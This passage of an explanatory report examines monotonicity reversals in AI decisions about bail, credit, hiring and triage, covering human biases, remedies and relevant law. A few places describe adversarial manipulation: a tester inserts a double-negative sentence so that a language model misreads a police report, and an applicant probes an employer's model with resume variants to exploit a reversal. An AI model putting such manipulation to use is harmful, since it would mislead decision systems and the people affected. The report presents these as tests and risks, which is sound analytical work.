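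These results could also have an explanation other than averaging. Two hours of community service is so little that students may have concluded the state did not take littering seriously. Weaver and colleagues considered this kind of inference for the iPod, where people might take one free song as a sign of a mediocre player. They found that the effect did not depend on how well people knew iPods, but the check was weak because they had those data for only part of a sample of about 40. A later experiment supports averaging more directly. When judges had to memorise each part of the scholarship instead of forming a general impression, their ratings came closer to what adding would produce.

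### When a flaw makes people like something more

In the presenter's paradox, adding something good makes an offer look worse, or adding a mild penalty makes the whole punishment seem milder. The blemishing effect is stranger, because a plain flaw makes a good product more attractive. Averaging cannot explain this, since adding a negative fact to positive ones always lowers the average.

Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, propose that people who are paying little attention form a favourable impression from the first facts they read. A minor flaw then makes them look back at those facts, which now seem even better. In three experiments, the researchers compared a purely positive description with one that included a small flaw:

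| Product and flaw | People | Little effort, without and with flaw | More effort, without and with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking boots in only two colours (interest, 1–7) | 141 | 3.29, 4.26 | 4.24, 3.36 |
| Slightly broken chocolate bar (bars bought) | 235 | 0.21, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.25 |
| Champagne glasses without a hard box (willingness to try, 1–5) | 83 | 2.74, 3.83 | 3.94, 2.83 |

The first experiment reduced people's effort by having them count how often they looked away from the screen. The second compared students approached just before an exam with students approached while walking across campus, and the third used a questionnaire on thinking style. In all three, the flaw helped among people who made little effort and hurt among the rest. The effects in the low-effort groups were roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

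In a fourth experiment, 136 people read about good hiking boots and saw a photograph of them beside a damaged shoebox, but the order varied. Low-effort participants rated the boots higher when the photograph came last (2.17 on a scale from −3 to 3) than when it came first (1.45). The order made no difference for the other participants. The effect therefore requires a minor flaw that follows something positive, and a reader who is not thinking hard.

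The evidence for the blemishing effect is weaker than four successful experiments suggest. Several key comparisons only just reach the usual 5% threshold, and one that Ein-Gar and colleagues report as below it (t = 1.92, for the students on a walk) comes to about 5.6% in a two-sided test. No independent replication seems to have appeared in more than a decade. A study of real shoppers at a large British online retailer, by Varga and Albuquerque, found the opposite. As Bocconi University describes it, one negative review cut the probability of purchase by 41.8% among customers who scrolled down to the reviews. This suggests that the blemishing effect is uncommon when people choose carefully. It doesn't refute the effect, since people who look for reviews are presumably making an effort and a bad review may be more than a minor flaw.

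The order of the facts is the easiest condition to test in a language model. The triage models that settled on a level from the first few turns of a conversation show that early facts can dominate a model's judgement. If a small debt helps a loan applicant when it comes after a good salary and a long job history, but hurts when it comes before them, something like blemishing may be the cause. If the debt helps in either position, blemishing does not explain the effect.

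### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Models might pick up these habits from the human writing they learn from, but the little direct evidence there is points against it. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave six models real people's survey answers, had the models answer further questions as those people would, and checked whether the models reproduced 16 effects found in the human sample. The three DeepSeek models did not show the less-is-more effect, which is psychologists' name for Hsee's finding and some related ones.

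DeepSeek V4-Flash did not show the less-is-more effect, but it reproduced 11 of the 16 effects, more than any other model, so this was not part of a general failure to imitate people. The two older DeepSeek models reproduced seven each. In many tasks the models gave the textbook answer where people do not, perhaps because these famous problems were in their training data. For example, when asked how many African countries there are, three of the models nearly always gave the correct number, 54, despite the misleading figure in the question. A model could recognise a famous puzzle and still average the facts in an unfamiliar bail file. The models were also playing particular people, so their answers may differ from the ones they would give when deciding a case themselves.

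Language models do show some human biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight well-known biases and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model. Bias was usually lower in larger models and with more detailed prompts. The eight biases included anchoring and framing, but not averaging facts or favouring an option because of a minor flaw, so the results do not show whether any of the 45 models does either.

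A researcher could test averaging by writing 20 bail files with one grave offence and 20 with one trivial offence, then making a second version of each with the same minor offence added. Running each version 75 times would be enough to detect a change in approval from 40% to 60% in a single file, and would take only 6,000 prompts in total. If averaging is the cause, the added offence should raise approvals in the files with a grave offence and lower them in the files with a trivial one.

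## Ways to prevent reversals and how well they work

Researchers have tried to make models more consistent by changing their prompts, training and design, but few have measured whether reversals became rarer. Building a model to be monotone rules out reversals, but such a model needs its facts as numbers or categories. A system that starts from a written case file therefore still needs a language model to read it.

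### Prompting for consistency

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to get consistent forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 by prompting them to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both. For example, a model asked whether women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 would first write down the question of whether they will hold half or fewer. The model considers the same pair of questions whichever one a user asks, so its forecasts for the two should add up to 100% more often.

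The table gives the share of strong violations at temperature 0. Bayes' rule links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, before | GPT-3.5-turbo, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 52.6% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4's strong violations on opposite questions fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. On paraphrases they rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18, which could be chance. The trial doesn't prove that fixing one kind of inconsistency makes another worse, but it gives little reason to expect that fixing one kind will reduce another. Another prompt told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering, but this brought no clear improvement, even on paraphrases.

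The team did not test these prompts on monotonicity. A similar prompt for bail could tell the model to decide the case as written, decide it again with one more conviction and with one fewer, and make the three answers consistent. Reversals could still occur between separate files. Given a man with two convictions, the model might decide to approve bail for one conviction but refuse it for two or three. Given the same man with three convictions, it might approve bail for two, three or four. Each set of answers is consistent, but the man gets bail with three convictions and not with two.

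### Taking a majority vote

If a model approves a file with probability p on each run, the majority of n runs (with n odd) approves it with probability

M(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Because M(p) rises with p, voting never changes which of two files is more likely to get approval. It pushes probabilities above 50% towards 100% and those below 50% towards 0%. The table shows how often the model refuses the better file and approves the worse one:

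| Approval probability, better file | Approval probability, worse file | Wrong-way pairs, one run | Wrong-way pairs, majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 27% | 8% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 57% |

The model in the top row is monotone, and voting removes two-thirds of its chance errors. When a model approves the better file 10% of the time and the worse file 30% of the time, voting hides the reversal by turning most of the approvals into refusals. When the rates are 40% and 60%, voting makes the reversal more common.

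A vote over different wordings can prevent more reversals than a vote over identical prompts. If the word "three" happens to raise the probability of approval in one wording but not in others, its effect mostly cancels out. Varying the wording doesn't help if adding a conviction raises that probability in most wordings.

### Training and checking with counterfactual pairs

Two labelled cases in a training set usually differ in many ways, so they don't show a model which fact decided the outcome. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) added pairs that do show this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether an answer meets a given standard, such as being correct. For each labelled answer, a second model wrote a version meant to deserve the opposite verdict, and a third model checked the pair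 in both orders. They trained the judge on both single answers and pairs, but tested it only on single answers.

Its average score over six standards rose from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Training on pairs alone gave a score of 75.9, barely above the original model's 74.5.

These scores measure accuracy, and a more accurate judge could still produce reversals. The pairs also differ from those a bail model would need, because every edit is supposed to change the verdict, while most added convictions should leave a bail decision as it was. A penalty during training could handle such pairs. If z is the log-odds of approval for the better file and z′ for the worse one, the penalty could be

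max(0, z′ − z)²

which is zero unless the worse file has the higher approval probability.

A model could avoid this penalty by refusing bail to everyone. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that answers questions about medical images. Training it only to give paraphrased questions the same answer could lead to a trivial solution, so the training also rewarded correct answers. A bail model would need a similar second goal, which requires some decisions that people accept as right.

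Another approach leaves the deciding model unchanged and gives it altered cases to read. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), one model writes the altered cases and another rejects implausible ones. Training the writing model on about 3,000 altered cases let the unchanged model predict deaths in hospital nearly as well as a model trained directly on 41,886 examples. This result also concerns predictive performance, not reversals.

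Training on comparisons may not move a model in the intended direction. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies how a model's probabilities respond to changes in its training comparisons, and finds that the strictest forms of the expected response are unlikely to hold in practice, especially for language models.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses altered questions to check a model's answers. The model answers a question, changes one fact and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers differ, the software discards the attempt and starts over. Agreement took 3.97 attempts on average. On arithmetic problems with an extra condition, the method helped most of the small models tested, but results on programming problems were mixed. The team also rewarded agreement during training. A model they deliberately trained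 for too long showed signs of learning that the first and third answers should match, whatever the question.

A check that compares only the first and last answers would miss a reversal in the middle one. If the model decides a case with two convictions, then three, then two again, the answers NO, YES, NO pass because both answers for two convictions are NO. To catch the reversal, the software must also compare the middle answer with the other two.

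### Models built to be monotone

The linear models described earlier are monotone in convictions as long as the weight on convictions isn't negative. The same idea works for a neural network, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a function that never decreases. If no weight between the convictions and the final score is negative, another conviction can't lower any neuron's output, so it can't lower the final score.

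Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, keep the required weights non-negative by using their absolute values. Facts with no required direction, such as age, can still have negative weights in the first layer. With the most common type of neuron, non-negative weights allow only curves that get steeper, so a tenth conviction would have to count at least as much as the first. Alif and Afrin therefore also include neurons whose output levels off.

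Decision trees need a different constraint. When splitting defendants by number of convictions, the software rejects any split that gives the group with more convictions a lower predicted risk. It also sets a limit between the two groups' predicted risks that later splits can't cross. Many models add up hundreds of such trees, and if no tree's prediction falls as convictions rise, the total can't fall either. Sharma and Wehrheim nevertheless found rare reversals in two LightGBM models with a monotone setting, so testing the finished software is still worthwhile.

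Alif and Afrin compared monotone networks with ordinary ones on six tasks, including COMPAS and German credit. On COMPAS, the ordinary networks broke at least one of four rules about criminal records on 87% of possible inputs and 61% of real test cases. These rates are far higher than those in the bail test because they count any slope in the wrong direction, even one too slight to change a decision. Counting only clearly wrong slopes reduces the 87% to 46%.

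Their results allow a comparison of two remedies:

- **Penalties during training** made violations rare. The best version kept them below 0.2% of possible inputs, but a search still found violations of 63% of the rules it tested.
- **Monotone networks** had no violations. Their accuracy was within 0.005 of the ordinary networks' on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, though the German data were too few to confirm that the two were equally accurate. Training took about one and a half times as long.

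Penalties work only if the two cases in each pair are identical except for the fact the rule concerns. Alif and Afrin instead compared random pairs of people and penalised predictions that differed in the wrong direction. A strong penalty raised the share of COMPAS inputs with violations to 97% and made predictions less accurate on every task. Random people differ in many ways, so a network can reduce this penalty by ignoring other facts that matter.

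The constraint may still be needed even with more data. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, simulated outcomes whose true values rose with every additional event, but by less each time. They drew 10,000 cases, averaged the outcomes for each number of events from zero to four, and repeated this 1,000 times. The averages dipped somewhere in 1.8% of the repeats with a fairly steep curve, and in 21.6% with the flattest curve. Few cases had many events, so the averages for those cases were imprecise. A model without the constraint can learn such accidental dips as if they were real.

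### Ranking one offence against another

The constraints so far concern one fact at a time, which Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call individual monotonicity. It guarantees that neither another felony nor another misdemeanour lowers the predicted risk, but not that the felony counts for more. For that they add pairwise monotonicity. If f is the predicted risk, u the number of felonies and v the number of misdemeanours, it requires

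f(u, v + c) ≤ f(u + c, v) for every c > 0

Weak pairwise monotonicity applies only when u and v are equal, while the strong form applies to all values. On COMPAS data, a model that satisfied only individual and weak pairwise monotonicity assigned a risk contribution of 0.37 to two felonies but 0.50 to one felony and one misdemeanour. With the strong form imposed, the contributions were 0.54 and 0.53. That model got 34.3% of predictions wrong, compared with 33.8% for an ordinary network, and the two ranked defendants equally well.

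Such a flaw could encourage borrowers to delay payment. In one credit-scoring example, a borrower with a payment 30 to 59 days late could have improved their score by waiting until it was at least 60 days late. Individual monotonicity allowed this because waiting reduces the count of payments 30 to 59 days late and increases another count.

Pairwise monotonicity also requires people to agree on more rankings. A longer delay is plainly worse than a shorter one, but a felony isn't always worse than a misdemeanour, as with the forged cheques earlier. If the ranking is wrong, the constraint forces the model to repeat the error in every case. Chen and Ye also enforced their constraints with penalties at selected points, so they have no proof that the model is free of violations elsewhere.

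### Monotonicity inside a language model

Because a language model reads text, the number of convictions is not a separate input whose weights a developer could constrain. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* instead constrains part of the processing inside T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. In this kind of model, each token has a list of numbers, h, that successive layers update. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token's list separately.

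The method chooses several directions of meaning, which could include severity, and measures h along them. If A is the matrix that takes these measurements, each feed-forward layer becomes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

where g is a small network without negative weights and A⁺ converts its output back into a change in h. This guarantees that

Ah ≤ Ah′ ⟹ AF(h) ≤ AF(h′)

If h′ measures at least as high as h in every chosen direction before the layer, it still does afterwards.

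The guarantee covers only the order of internal states, so the model can still put case files in the wrong order. Suppose the attention layers, which remain unconstrained, give a severity of 0.7 to a file with two convictions and 0.6 to the same file with three. If the other measurements are equal, the feed-forward layer preserves this wrong order. According to the paper, its definition does not make the whole model monotone.

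The experiments tested the constraint on summarizing news articles, so they don't show whether it would make decisions reverse less often. The constraint lowered a score for overlap with reference summaries from 25.0 to 24.2. Attacks that replaced up to five tokens succeeded 19% of the time with the constraint, down from 63% without it.

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, place the constraint at the end of the model. Their layer estimates a proportion between 0 and 1 from the model's internal state and chooses the nearest of eight ordered labels, from "none" to "all". A higher estimate can't produce a lower label, but the estimate itself can be wrong. In a test on phrases such as "most of most", the layer was always right when the researchers supplied the true proportion, because the same layer defined the right answers. When the model had to estimate the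 proportion from the text, it was right only 31% of the time, and all the errors came from wrong estimates.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

In a hybrid system, the language model extracts the facts and a fixed monotone rule makes the decision. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) presents a design for minor traffic offences in South Korea. A language model reads the police documents, lists the factors that affect the sentence and links each to the passage it came from. A prosecutor or other legal professional must approve every factor. The solver Z3, which LexGuard also uses, then applies the country's 2026 sentencing guidelines.

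For driving without a licence, the rule compares the number of aggravating and mitigating factors. The fine is 1.5 to 3 million won if there are more aggravating factors, and normally 0.5 to 1.5 million if there are more mitigating ones. Equal numbers usually lead to a fine of 1 to 2 million, although factors about the offence can outweigh factors about the offender. The rule recommends prison if aggravating factors outnumber mitigating ones by at least two. If the system extracts the factors correctly, adding an aggravating factor can never make the result more lenient.

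An invented case shows how a reading error can bring the reversal back. A man without a licence has carried paying passengers, which counts here as one aggravating factor. A tester adds this sentence to the police report: "It would be wrong to say that he posed no danger to pedestrians." The language model overlooks "it would be wrong to say" and records "no danger to pedestrians" as a mitigating factor.

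| File | Aggravating factors | Mitigating factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | Fine of 1.5 to 3 million won |
| Worse, read correctly | 2 | 0 | Prison |
| Worse, misread | 1 | 1 | Fine of 1 to 2 million won |

The added danger reduced the man's fine even though Z3 applied the rule correctly. Lee describes the calculated fine as free of hallucination, but this is true only of the calculation, not of the facts used in it.

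Double negatives are a known weakness of language models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of items with nested negation without worked examples, compared with 86% on basic logic. Reasoning helped, and newer models may do better.

Human reviewers should catch some of these errors, because Lee's design shows each extracted factor beside the highlighted source passage. They are less likely to catch a factor that the model overlooked, since nothing would be highlighted. If the added sentence made the model miss the paying passengers, for example, the reviewer would have to read the original documents to notice the omission. Lee has not yet built the full system or measured how accurately it extracts facts.

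Language models can also help write the rule and then take no part in the decisions. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) used a language model to propose rules for a medical checklist and software to test those rules on patient data. Each rule that applies adds one point, and a patient above a set total counts as high-risk. On eight prediction tasks, the checklists outperformed simple scores built with earlier methods. Clinicians can fill in the checklists from measurements, which avoids errors in reading prose.

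Such a checklist is monotone in its ticked boxes but not always in the underlying measurements, because the method allows rules that apply only within a range. If a patient gets a point for a heart rate between 100 and 130, a rise to 140 removes the point and could make the patient seem safer. Allowing only one-sided limits, such as "above 100", prevents this.

### Checking a decision before release

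If developers can't replace the model, the software around it can test each decision by running the model on edited copies of the file. After a refusal, the software makes the facts in the copies worse and checks whether the model approves any of them; after an approval, it makes the facts better and checks for refusals. Running the original and five edited copies three times each takes 18 model calls per decision instead of one.

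The extra runs prevent many false alarms. The model described earlier approves 1% of the time whatever the record, so a check that runs it once on each of five worse copies would flag about 490 of 10,000 refusals. Taking the majority of three runs on each copy lowers the approval rate to 0.03%, and the check would flag about 15.

A table of facts is easier to edit than a written file. For example, a third conviction may also have to appear in the list of past sentences and the probation report, and changing only one would make the file contradict itself. A check can also find only the reversals that its chosen edits expose.

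When a check fails, the software should hold the decision and run both the original and edited files again, more than once, to see whether the difference persists. It should not keep rerunning them until the answers agree, because that would release the first consistent pair, even if it is wrong, and hide a persistent reversal. The answer to the original file may be the wrong one, so someone with the authority to decide should judge that case, preferably before seeing the model's answers. In triage, where waiting can be dangerous, staff can use the more urgent level in the meantime. Developers should record which fact caused each failure and stop using the model for the affected cases if the same fact keeps causing failures.

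When a case has only a few facts, software can ensure that worse facts never lead to a more favourable final decision. It queries the model on the case and every worse version, stores the answers, and approves the case if the model approved any of them. If a man with three convictions is approved, the same man with two will be approved as well. The number of versions grows quickly as facts are added. Two classes of charge, 0 to 20 convictions, and 0 to 5 juvenile charges of each of two kinds give 1,512 combinations.

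This method can also spread a mistake. If the model wrongly approves the worst version of a file, the software will approve all the others too. The stricter alternative approves a case only if the model approves it and every better version, but then one mistaken refusal of the best version would keep everyone in jail.

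## What reversals mean for courts, lenders, employers and hospitals

The harm a reversal does depends on whether the model's answer takes effect at once, moves someone up or down a list, or goes to a person who makes the decision. All the reversals described so far came from experiments. The role language models play in real decisions differs between courts, lending, employment and medicine.

### Who uses language models, and for what

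In criminal justice, language models mostly seem to advise. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) presents a method for evaluating such systems and applies it to some already in use. Komarla founded a nonprofit that builds software for resentencing in California. The paper focuses on reports, summaries and draft letters, which users check and correct. Judges who use software in bail decisions usually get a risk score from a statistical tool. Researchers in India have used language models to predict bail outcomes, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, but this research didn't determine whether anyone was released or jailed.

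Lenders mostly rely on models other than language models. Tan (2026) reports in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that simple scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending and that decision trees with monotone constraints are increasingly common. A bank could still use a language model to read an applicant's documents before applying the scorecard. In April 2026, US bank regulators planned to ask banks how they use generative AI.

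Employers use the software to rank and filter applicants, and a ranking in effect rejects anyone too far down the list for a recruiter to read. Castleman and colleagues cite a claim that about 90% of employers use AI tools for this, though the figure isn't limited to language models. They suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, and that some recruiters do so without permission. Reliable figures are hard to get because companies keep their use of these tools secret.

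ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool in the triage test described earlier, advises patients without a nurse seeing the answer first, so a reversal could lead someone whose symptoms have worsened to stay at home.

### Why an outsider would rarely see a reversal

Each applicant gets one decision on one file, so a man refused bail with two convictions can't find out what the model would have decided with three. He could look for another defendant who matches him in everything except the third conviction, but close matches are rare. The court records that Rosen and Culotta (2026) collected from one mid-sized American city for *From Arraignment to Resolution* contain 2,139 types of charge.

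The clerks in that city describe each hearing in free text. Rosen and Culotta note that oversight bodies have few tools for auditing individual hearings. Volunteers watch court sessions in many places, but they can attend only some of them. Rosen and Culotta trained a model to predict what would happen next in a case, then altered the facts and found that its predictions depended most on the number of prior cases. This kind of analysis helps describe a court's habits, but it can't show what a particular judge or piece of software would have done with a different record.

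Later events don't expose the mistake either. In the Pennsylvania records that *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* examines, defendants failed to appear in only 0.01% of the cases in which the court denied bail, because nearly all of these defendants were in jail. The data therefore can't show which of them the court jailed by mistake.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system has no reversals. The organisation that runs the system can detect them much more easily than the people affected, because it can change one fact in a file and run the model again.

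### The harm to individuals

Whether anyone complains about a reversal depends on which of the two decisions is wrong. A defendant wrongly refused bail loses his freedom and may well appeal. A defendant with a worse record who is wrongly granted bail won't object, but he may go on to harm someone. Complaints will therefore reveal wrong refusals more often than wrong approvals.

Reversals also make explanations misleading. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant with three late payments but would have approved the same applicant with four. If the refusal letter gives "late payments" as the reason, the applicant will wrongly conclude that three were too many.

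Accurate advice on how to get a better decision can also mislead applicants. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with four open loans, but would approve her with two and refuse her with one. The lender tells her that it would have approved her with two. She assumes that fewer is better, pays off three to be safe, and is refused again.

Someone who knows about a reversal can also exploit it by making their own case look worse. Defendants have little opportunity to do this because courts keep their records, but job seekers write their own resumes. If an employer uses a general-purpose model without adapting it, an applicant can give the same model the job advertisement and several versions of a resume, then send whichever version does best. This would work only some of the time, because the applicant wouldn't know the employer's prompt and a different prompt can change many answers. When it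 worked, an applicant who left out a real skill would rank above an equally qualified one who listed it.

In lending, the same incentive could change what people do as well as what they write, as with the borrower who gained by delaying a payment.

### From rates to people

In the 2023 bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to three of 1,560 real defendants but approved it for otherwise identical defendants with worse records. At that rate, about 190 of every 100,000 defendants would stay in jail even though a worse record would have got them out.

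Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 1,560 were a random sample of future defendants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40 to 560 per 100,000. At temperature 0.5 there was only one such case, or 64 per 100,000. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated among all defendants or only those the model refuses, since this kind of reversal can happen only to the latter. If the model refused half of the 1,560, the rate among refused defendants would be about 385 per 100,000, but the published results don't include the number of refusals.

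The figure of 190 can't be applied to a current model or a real court. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer models could reverse more often or less often. It was given a few sentences about each defendant, whereas a real file may be many pages long. The test may also have missed some reversals and counted some chance answers as reversals. The experiment had no judge who could overrule the model. To find its own rate, a court has to test its system on files like the ones it handles.

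### What the law requires

None of American credit law, the guidance for American banks, New York City's hiring law or the EU's AI Act requires a monotonicity test. Some of these rules could still lead an organisation to run one.

A US lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this duty, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

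A notice explaining a refusal can be accurate and still hide a reversal. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has lived at an address for five years but would approve the same person after two. A notice that lists "length of residence" correctly names the deciding factor but omits that the longer residence counted against the applicant. Without that detail, the applicant will naturally assume that five years was too short and miss the fault.

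Finding the true reasons is also harder with a language model than with a scorecard. One method that the CFPB accepts is to compare the points an applicant scored on each factor with the average and list the largest shortfalls. A language model doesn't give points for each fact, so a lender could instead improve one fact at a time and see which change raises the approval probability most, provided the results were close enough to those of the accepted methods. If an improvement lowers the probability, the lender has a possible reversal to investigate. Lenders might therefore find reversals while preparing their refusal notices, although the rule doesn't require them to look for any.

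Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, despite recent changes in policy. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the underlying regulation remains. The bureau has since amended that regulation, with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, including the end of liability for neutral policies that harm one group more than another, but none of them concerns the reasons for a refusal.

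American credit law has one rule about which way a fact may move a decision. A statistical scoring system may consider age, but it may not count an applicant's age against them if they are 62 or older. The rule applies only to age, not to income, debts or late payments.

In April 2026, three federal regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on managing the risks of models with looser guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

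Even the 2011 guidance probably did not require monotonicity. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) says that this guidance made monotonicity a governance requirement. But in the companion paper on temporal aggregation, Tan calls strict monotonicity the paper's own commitment and "not a regulatory mandate". The second description is safer, because both papers trace the requirement to a general expectation that models be sound and explainable.

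Banks' own practice is stricter than the 2026 guidance. Tan reports that a bank's validation team would reject a scorecard that lowered a borrower's estimated risk for using more of a credit limit, however well the scorecard fitted the data. Nothing in the guidance leads a bank to apply the same standard to a language model.

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its central calculation compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. These rates can't reveal a reversal, because a tool that selects 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women gets the same result whether it chose the 20 best-qualified people in each group or the 20 least qualified. Castleman and colleagues propose using their resume pairs to audit validity as well as fairness, which would let audits detect reversals.

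The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering reversals, but its main duties don't apply yet. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including employment screening and credit scoring, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Some uses in courts and the triage of emergency patients are also classed as high-risk. The duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

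A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore install a system in November 2027 and stay outside the duties for as long as it left the design alone. Providers often release new versions of their language models, so it could matter a great deal whether replacing the underlying model with a newer version counts as a significant change.

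When the duties do apply, the relevant text will be the European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and robustness, which has two passages that might cover reversals. One requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This seems to mean that the level must not drop over time, so a model that produced the same few reversals every year could meet the requirement. The other requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within them. A reversal is an inconsistency in the ordinary sense, so this passage is the better basis for requiring a test.

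The article sets no threshold or test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include tests of monotonicity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness rules, so courts may not read them broadly.

The amended Act may also help by giving regulators access. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise the system and can order the company to provide access. An official could then run the same file twice with one fact changed, which an applicant can't do. Exceptions include systems for the administration of justice, which other authorities will continue to supervise.

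### Should one reversal disqualify a system?

Fluri and colleagues consider any reversal unacceptable in a system that decides about real people. Tan similarly considers a credit-scoring model that breaks the constraint inadmissible "regardless of its predictive accuracy". Others would compare the system with the people it replaces, who are inconsistent too.

The strict view is convincing where the facts fit in a table. In Tan's tests on simulated data, the constraint lowered accuracy by less than 0.0017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the monotone networks described earlier also lost very little accuracy. A lender that can remove reversals with almost no loss of accuracy has no good reason to keep them.

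Decisions that depend on reading prose have no comparable guarantee. A rule that excluded every decision-maker capable of a reversal would also exclude people. The students in the littering experiment, for example, rated a larger penalty as less severe.

Courts can also produce reversals when every judge is consistent. Suppose a strict judge releases defendants with at most one conviction and a lenient judge releases those with up to four. If the court assigns cases at random, a man with two convictions and a man with three each have an even chance of meeting either judge. In a quarter of such pairs, the man with two convictions is jailed while the man with three is released. The opposite happens in another quarter, so the court doesn't favour the worse record overall. But in each reversal, the man with two convictions is treated just as badly as if one model had decided both cases. A single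 model that applied one standard to everyone would avoid these reversals.

That example is invented, and measuring real judges is difficult. A judge who reads the same file twice, with one conviction added the second time, will probably remember the first version, so researchers would have to give the two versions to different groups of judges and compare the shares who grant release. This could show that judges as a group favour the worse record, but not which individual judges do.

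*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cites research on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 suggesting that algorithms could improve on judges' bail decisions in other respects. That research used statistical models, so it doesn't show that a language model would do better than judges.

A comparison between a model and people should count all errors, not only reversals. Suppose a panel of reviewers makes wrong decisions on 200 of every 1,000 loan applicants, and a model makes wrong decisions on 100, a few of them because of reversals. Rejecting the model because it has reversals would give 100 more people the wrong decision. Anyone who would reject it for that reason would have to explain why those few errors matter more than the 100 additional errors.

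What a reversal means may depend on whether anyone can measure the system's errors. Lenders find out whether the borrowers they approved repay, but not whether the people they refused would have. Courts, similarly, can't find out what the defendants they jail would have done if released. When nobody can establish a system's overall accuracy, a reversal is one of the few mistakes that anyone can prove, and it is hard to check a claim that the system is better than people on average.

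A stable reversal in a widely used model affects every matching file wherever the model is in use, whereas one judge's lapse affects one courtroom. The model's fault is also easier to find and fix, because testers can run the model thousands of times. This is a reason to treat stable reversals differently from chance ones, which belong in the overall comparison with human error. Once testers have confirmed a stable reversal, it is a known defect, and an organisation that keeps using the model for the affected cases can't excuse it by pointing out that judges are inconsistent too.

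### What a human reviewer can catch

Having a person make the final decision protects against reversals less than it may seem to. The reviewer normally sees one file and one recommendation, and either recommendation in a reversal can look reasonable on its own. For example, a judge who reads a recommendation to refuse bail to a man with two convictions cannot tell that the model would have recommended releasing him if he had three.

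A reviewer can still prevent a reversal by disagreeing with the model for other reasons. Suppose the model refuses the better file and approves the worse one. The reviewer follows each recommendation with a fixed probability, independently for the two files, and otherwise applies a consistent standard of their own. The table shows how often the reversal survives:

| Reviewer's own view of the two files | Follows the model 90% of the time | Follows the model 50% of the time |
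|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 90% | 50% |
| Approve both | 90% | 50% |
| Approve the better, refuse the worse | 81% | 25% |

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the model removes few reversals. Disagreeing more often removes more of them, but then the model contributes less to the decisions.

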